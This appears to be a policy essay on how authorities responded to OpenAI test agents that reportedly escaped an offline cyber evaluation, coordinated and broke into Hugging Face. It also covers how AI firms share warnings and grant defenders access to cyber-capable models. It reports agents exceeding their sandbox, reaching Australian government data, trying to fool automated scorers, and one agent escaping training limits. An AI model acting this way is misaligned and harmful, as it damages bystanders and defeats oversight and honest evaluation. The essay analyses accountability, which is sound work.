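OpenAI's chief executive co-signed the June 2026 open letter asking for mandatory DNA screening. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the attackers in the earlier cases, who came from outside the defending group, these agents belonged to one of its members, since OpenAI also supplies security teams with tools for finding flaws.

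A member such as OpenAI should be easier to hold to account than a foreign hacker, because everyone knows where it is, it has money and a reputation to lose, and American courts can give it orders. But nobody outside the company was watching its tests.

### From the break-in to the published reports

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, many contacted one another and reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated, of which about 700 joined the attack.

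Hugging Face's security team spotted the agents and locked them out on July 13. Many had already stopped running the day before, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and reported that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

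Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, and said so publicly the next day. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when the two companies made contact. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who drew up a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave in August, wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI had noticed the unusual activity without knowing that its agents had attacked another company. In either case, Hugging Face was already dealing with the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it.

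OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company investigated, paused some tests and approved a restart on July 7, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI traced the behavior back to May. The company ran the tests, monitored them and decided when they could resume, so no other body had a reason to object.

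On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published a 91-page analysis by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited the three investigators and could have refused them access. They were to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI asked them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

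They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the main channel through which the agents communicated. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

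The data on the attack itself was fairly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small gaps.

The limits on the investigators' questions mattered more. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The investigators did not examine the questions a regulator would probably have started with: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, whether the attack was part of a pattern, and whether OpenAI's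 own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the analysis, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. To limit the effect of such removals, the investigators won the right to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without their noting the removal, and they wrote that it had not. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

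Another weakness was that three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They also judged that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

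Even so, the investigators corrected OpenAI's first account. In July, the company had said that the agents were after the test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions more carefully would not stop an agent that is looking for a way to cheat the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, required by law if companies refuse. The NTSB can demand evidence and publish what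 it finds, but it leaves penalties to others. An investigator with those powers could be useful without punishing anyone, because courts and regulators could rely on its findings.

METR had proposed a milder, voluntary approach in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log every such incident and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. It had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

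### The Medicare portal in Australia

Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it saw the intruders, but in an earlier case in Australia the victim apparently noticed nothing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarizes allegations that OpenAI's models obtained nonpublic data from Australian government websites in June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

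OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing its agents' past activity because of the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government in September, nearly three months after the access, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. By contrast, the public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion three days after it ended, and learned who was responsible within another five days.

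If anyone had noticed the Australian access in June, OpenAI would have had a clear warning before July. Reporting duties like those in the European Union would not have helped much, because a hospital's 24-hour deadline starts only when it learns of the attack. When the victim doesn't know, only the party whose agents did it can report it. That party has the most to lose by reporting, and it decides how hard to look and when to tell.

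### What each authority could impose

Many bodies responded to these incidents. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Authority | What it had done | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shut down the main model and paused some training | Any limit on its own work, for as long as it chose |
| US senators | Sent OpenAI questions | Hearings, or a new law if Congress passed one |
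| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | A lawsuit over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve its records | Lawsuits under their own states' laws |
| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Through a court, orders to change its practices, loss of profits and civil penalties |
| EU's AI Office | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information | Fines, if the EU's AI Act covers the tests |
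| Australia's parliament | Held a hearing | Publicity, or a new Australian law |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | Nothing that a court would enforce |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them | Whatever the company agreed to |
| State audit laws, such as Illinois SB 315 | No audits had begun under the Illinois law | Regular outside checks |

OpenAI's own measures came first and set it back the most. It paused one kind of training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). These pauses were sacrifices for a company racing its rivals, but OpenAI decided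 when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after the company detected the behavior, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from the two parties. In November, Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan was planning hearings on AI safety for the new Congress, but she was prompted by a government test in which chatbots helped plan terrorist attacks. The new Congress will meet in January 2027, so any law is still some way off.

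The White House accord of September 29 was the government's main attempt at a common standard. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). One day later, Ruberry (2026) reported the FTC's investigation of AI labs in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The accord and the investigation could work together, since a company that breaks a public safety promise may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can sue over deception. In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, and it intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

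Embedded evaluators are outside experts who would work inside an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive committed his company in September to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The METR and Redwood investigation began after the damage, whereas an embedded evaluator at OpenAI in early July might have asked why the tests were restarting. But an evaluator invited by the company would have less protection than the West Basin's watermaster, whom a court appointed and no pumper could dismiss for reporting too much. State audit laws could require companies to admit evaluators, but audits under Illinois's law have not yet begun.

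### Laws written for something else

Most of these authorities had to stretch their laws to fit the case. The FTC protects consumers, but the test harmed Hugging Face as a bystander, not as a customer. The criminal law used to convict Robert Morris over his worm applies to people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

Europe has the same difficulty. The Commission found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate and used powers that took effect in August to demand more, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so experts doubt that it applies. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the European market. By mid-October the Commission had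 found no violation and imposed no penalty.

A rule for this situation could be simple. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, suggested in September that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they have instructed in security tests end up hacking someone. This is close to Varian's conclusion that a fine works best when it falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by isolating its tests better, whereas every website owner would have had to prepare for an intruder they had no reason to expect.

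### California's lawsuit

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some leverage over OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that contained security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, then issued a subpoena, and sued on November 16.

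California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests and that the tests are a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. He writes that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. But if the figure is right, the state's inquiry revealed incidents that OpenAI had not publicly reported.

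The state also got less than it asked for. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and heavily edited messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found. He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the July attack and found three in which its models had got into other organizations' systems. But problems at other labs don't show that OpenAI took enough care.

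The fine could be very small. California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about as much as the outside investigators spent on computing in six days. If it instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, the total would be far larger. A court order would probably matter more than the fine, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests and punish it for disobeying. By December, no other authority had come close to imposing such requirements, and California's case had only just begun.

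### Accountability or attention

A company is held to account when it has to explain what it did, someone else judges the explanation, and an unfavorable judgment has consequences for the company. By December 2026, the overlapping authorities had obtained many explanations and a judgment had been sought in one lawsuit, but no outside body had imposed any consequences, let alone graduated sanctions like those Ostrom described.

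Attention alone did not prevent another incident. On September 20, while the senators' questions were unanswered or barely answered and California's investigation was still open, another OpenAI agent allegedly escaped its limits during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before people stepped in. That response was much faster than in July. Outside pressure could explain the improvement, as could OpenAI's own wish to avoid another embarrassment, and there is no way to separate the two.

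The authorities also overlapped without coordinating much. The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI together in early August, but the others each sent their own demands, and a company can answer several such demands with the same published documents. Nearly all the authorities depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation, for evidence, so the arrangement had a single center in that respect. The main exception was Hugging Face, whose own records showed what the agents had done on its servers.

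Still, the overlap was worth having. The White House chose a voluntary accord, and a single national regulator under its direction might have stopped there. California did not need White House permission to sue. This is the benefit Carlisle and Gruby expect from redundancy. The 15 attorneys general also helped, with little effort, by ordering OpenAI to preserve records, which makes it riskier for the company to lose any.

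The effect on the rest of the industry depends on whether the California case reaches a judgment. An order would bind only OpenAI, but other AI companies run similar tests and many are in California, so it would give them an idea of how a court would treat them, as the Raymond Basin ruling did for other pumpers. If OpenAI settles on secret terms instead, its rivals will learn much less about how much care the law expects.

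## How AI developers share warnings and give defenders early access to models

AI companies can learn from the break-in at Hugging Face without waiting for a court. Since March 2025, the largest American developers have had an agreement to warn one another about dangers in their models. They also give chosen outside defenders early or less restricted access to models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In both cases, the companies largely decide what to share and with whom.

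### Warnings between companies and to governments

| Channel | Participants | What companies must share | State in December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI developers | Nothing, since sharing is voluntary | In use | What the Forum chooses to report |
| AI-ISAC, a planned sharing center for AI threats | None yet | Undecided | No launch announced | Nothing |
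| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | Companies that give it access to models | Nothing | In use | The results it publishes |
| Early access for the US government | Companies that volunteer | Nothing | Ordered in June 2026 | Little, because the tests are classified |

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that AI companies support. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their agreement covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

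- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as details of people who try to break into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at making biological weapons, attacking computers or acting without human control.

A company may discover wording that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The same wording may work on its rivals' models, so a private warning lets them block it. Sending the warning takes little effort, and the company can expect similar ones from the other five companies. Free-riding is easier to notice among six members than in an ISAC with thousands.

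In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety methods and information about security flaws, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies. In May the Forum called for clearer protections to encourage such exchanges (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), so fear of legal trouble probably discourages sharing among AI developers, as it does in other industries.

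A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone enforces it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI warned the other members about its agents before it told the public. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

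The AI-ISAC would be open to more than six companies. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan asked the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House cyber office to establish it, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior CISA official called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. In November, Trump's AI task force was still discussing national standards for reporting AI safety incidents. CISA was missing from the public discussions about the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

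Governments can also learn about a model by testing it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Companies can refuse to take part in testing, but when the institute publishes results like this, outsiders don't have to rely entirely on a company's description of its own product.

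The American arrangement is also voluntary. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers a classified assessment of their models' cyber abilities. The developer of a powerful enough model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and the government can help choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorize requiring a license before release.

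### A clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds

The same order created a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, which opened in mid-July. Companies can report flaws they find with AI to the clearinghouse, which checks the reports, removes duplicates and tries to get fixes to the people who need them. It uses a reporting system run by CERT/CC, the Pittsburgh center founded after the 1988 worm.

Security experts gave Cybersecurity Dive mixed opinions a month later. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling flaw reports, said a well-run clearinghouse could spare software maintainers a lot of noise. But she thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for the job and that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Others questioned why the Treasury Department was leading the effort.

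IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had each started their own coordination projects. With this many places to report a flaw, two researchers may send the same one to different projects, and its maintainer then has to read both reports. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said the private projects hoped to work with one another and with Gold Eagle, and expected a flowchart showing whom to tell in what order. The flowchart would give participants a shared rule for adjusting to one another, as polycentric governance requires, but in August they had not yet written it.

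### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it.

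Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them mainly for the harm a successful attack on their software could do, and estimated that in most cases an attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's ENISA also received access, according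 to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three levels of access (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026).

- Defense Access is for investigating attacks and analyzing flaws. Security teams, infrastructure operators and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
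- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organizations qualify.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government, but existing Glasswing members did not need new approval for the models they already used.

The level of access makes a large difference. Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model ten simulated attack challenges, five times each. With no special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, 4 attempts succeeded, and with Red Team Access, 34 did. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the Red Team Access result is about the same as the model's success rate without any safeguards. A hospital with Defense Access can therefore study an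 attack on its network, but can rarely use the model to rehearse one.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced Daybreak on May 11, five weeks after Mythos Preview. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* lists eight launch partners, including Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The standard model was open to general users, while verified defenders could get a version with fewer restrictions. A third model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had a limited release. OpenAI gave some members GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, which is less likely to refuse risky tasks, and added partners such as IBM and Accenture, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

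OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", CyberScoop reported. It wants to verify users and admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. But a security company that wants to build OpenAI's models into its products has to fill in a form, and OpenAI contacts the applicants it considers a good fit. OpenAI's approach therefore differs from Anthropic's mainly in how many defenders it hopes to admit, since a single company decides who gets access in both.

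Daybreak can reach many more organizations than it has partners, because the partners use the models to protect their own customers. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits also started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects had joined by the time ITPro reported on it, including the programming languages Python and Go.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

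Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on results. By May 22, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Independent security companies, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. At that rate, the full 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

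According to the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because most of the 90 days its policy normally allows before a flaw is published had not yet passed.

By October the partners had found at least 129,000 flaws and Anthropic another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 fixes, or about 7 percent of the total. The real share may be higher, since the data came from only 33 reports and organizations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic also collected the data by surveying customers of a model it sells. But it had little reason to understate the fixes, and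 Anthropic (2026) admitted on October 8 that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it afterward.

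If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an equivalent model between early August and early November 2026.

| Group | Date of access | Time before attackers caught up |
|---|---|---|
| First partners | April 7 | Four to seven months |
| Second group | June 2 | Two to five months |
| Applicants for Defense Access | October 6 | One month at most |

The first partners had a little longer, because many had been using the model for several weeks before April 7. The lag on test tasks may also differ from the lag in real attacks, since a criminal needs time to learn to use a new model. But an attacker who steals or jailbreaks a restricted model doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one.

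Several months is enough time to fix one flaw but not a backlog of them. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average. A software maker that learned of a flaw on April 7 and took the full 90 days to fix it would have finished on July 6, a month before the earliest date in this estimate. If it had learned of the flaw on June 2, it would have finished on August 31, which might already have been too late. Customers would still have to install the fix.

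### Defenders with little money

FIRST argued in a policy brief that such abilities soon spread and that poorly funded organizations are hit hardest. Many of those organizations do not write software, so early access to a model would help them less than the fixes that software makers produce with it. But published fixes help attackers too, who can now use AI to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. A small water utility may have only one technician to install them all, whereas a bank can hire more people.

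The AI companies have tried to reach such defenders. Anthropic created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), and began offering open-source projects free scans. OpenAI is working on a pilot for state and local governments with the Center for Internet Security (2026). These programs probably help most where they pay for people or reduce work, because free scans alone would give an overworked maintainer a longer list of flaws.

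### A few companies decide who is equipped

The defenders fit the definition of polycentric governance fairly well. Cisco does not need Anthropic's permission to fix a flaw in its own products, and partners share their methods with one another. The supply of models is much more centralized. Like a single controller, Anthropic sets the conditions for using its models, stores customers' data to watch for misuse and blocks requests that break the rules. It also bound Glasswing partners to confidentiality at first and later let them publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

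Competition limits this power. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. While they were unavailable, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* describes, so defenders could turn to a second supplier. But the two suppliers served some of the same companies, since at least four of Daybreak's eight named launch partners also had Mythos Preview. Both suppliers are also American, so a foreign power company that relies on them could lose access because of a US government decision.

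There is a good case for letting a few companies choose who gets early access. A model that finds a flaw for a defender can also find it for a criminal, so someone has to check applicants, and the developer can monitor how they use the model and cut off their access. The developer can also act quickly. If an international committee had taken four months to agree on the first 50 recipients, it might have used up the whole head start. Choosing the makers of widely used software is also efficient, because one fix from them can protect millions of people who never applied.

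This argument is strongest in the first weeks after a new model appears. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organizations, or one in a thousand if 200,000 need them. Once attackers have an open-weight equivalent, restrictions on the original mostly slow down defenders who obey the rules.

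The developers also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. Anthropic offers its program only on paid plans, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The White House order gives no one a legal right to early access, so a small hospital that neither company accepts would have no claim against either.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for this work. It could set the criteria and hear appeals while the developers continued to run the models and watch for misuse. The body would have to exist before the next powerful model appears, because setting it up afterward could take longer than the head start defenders get.
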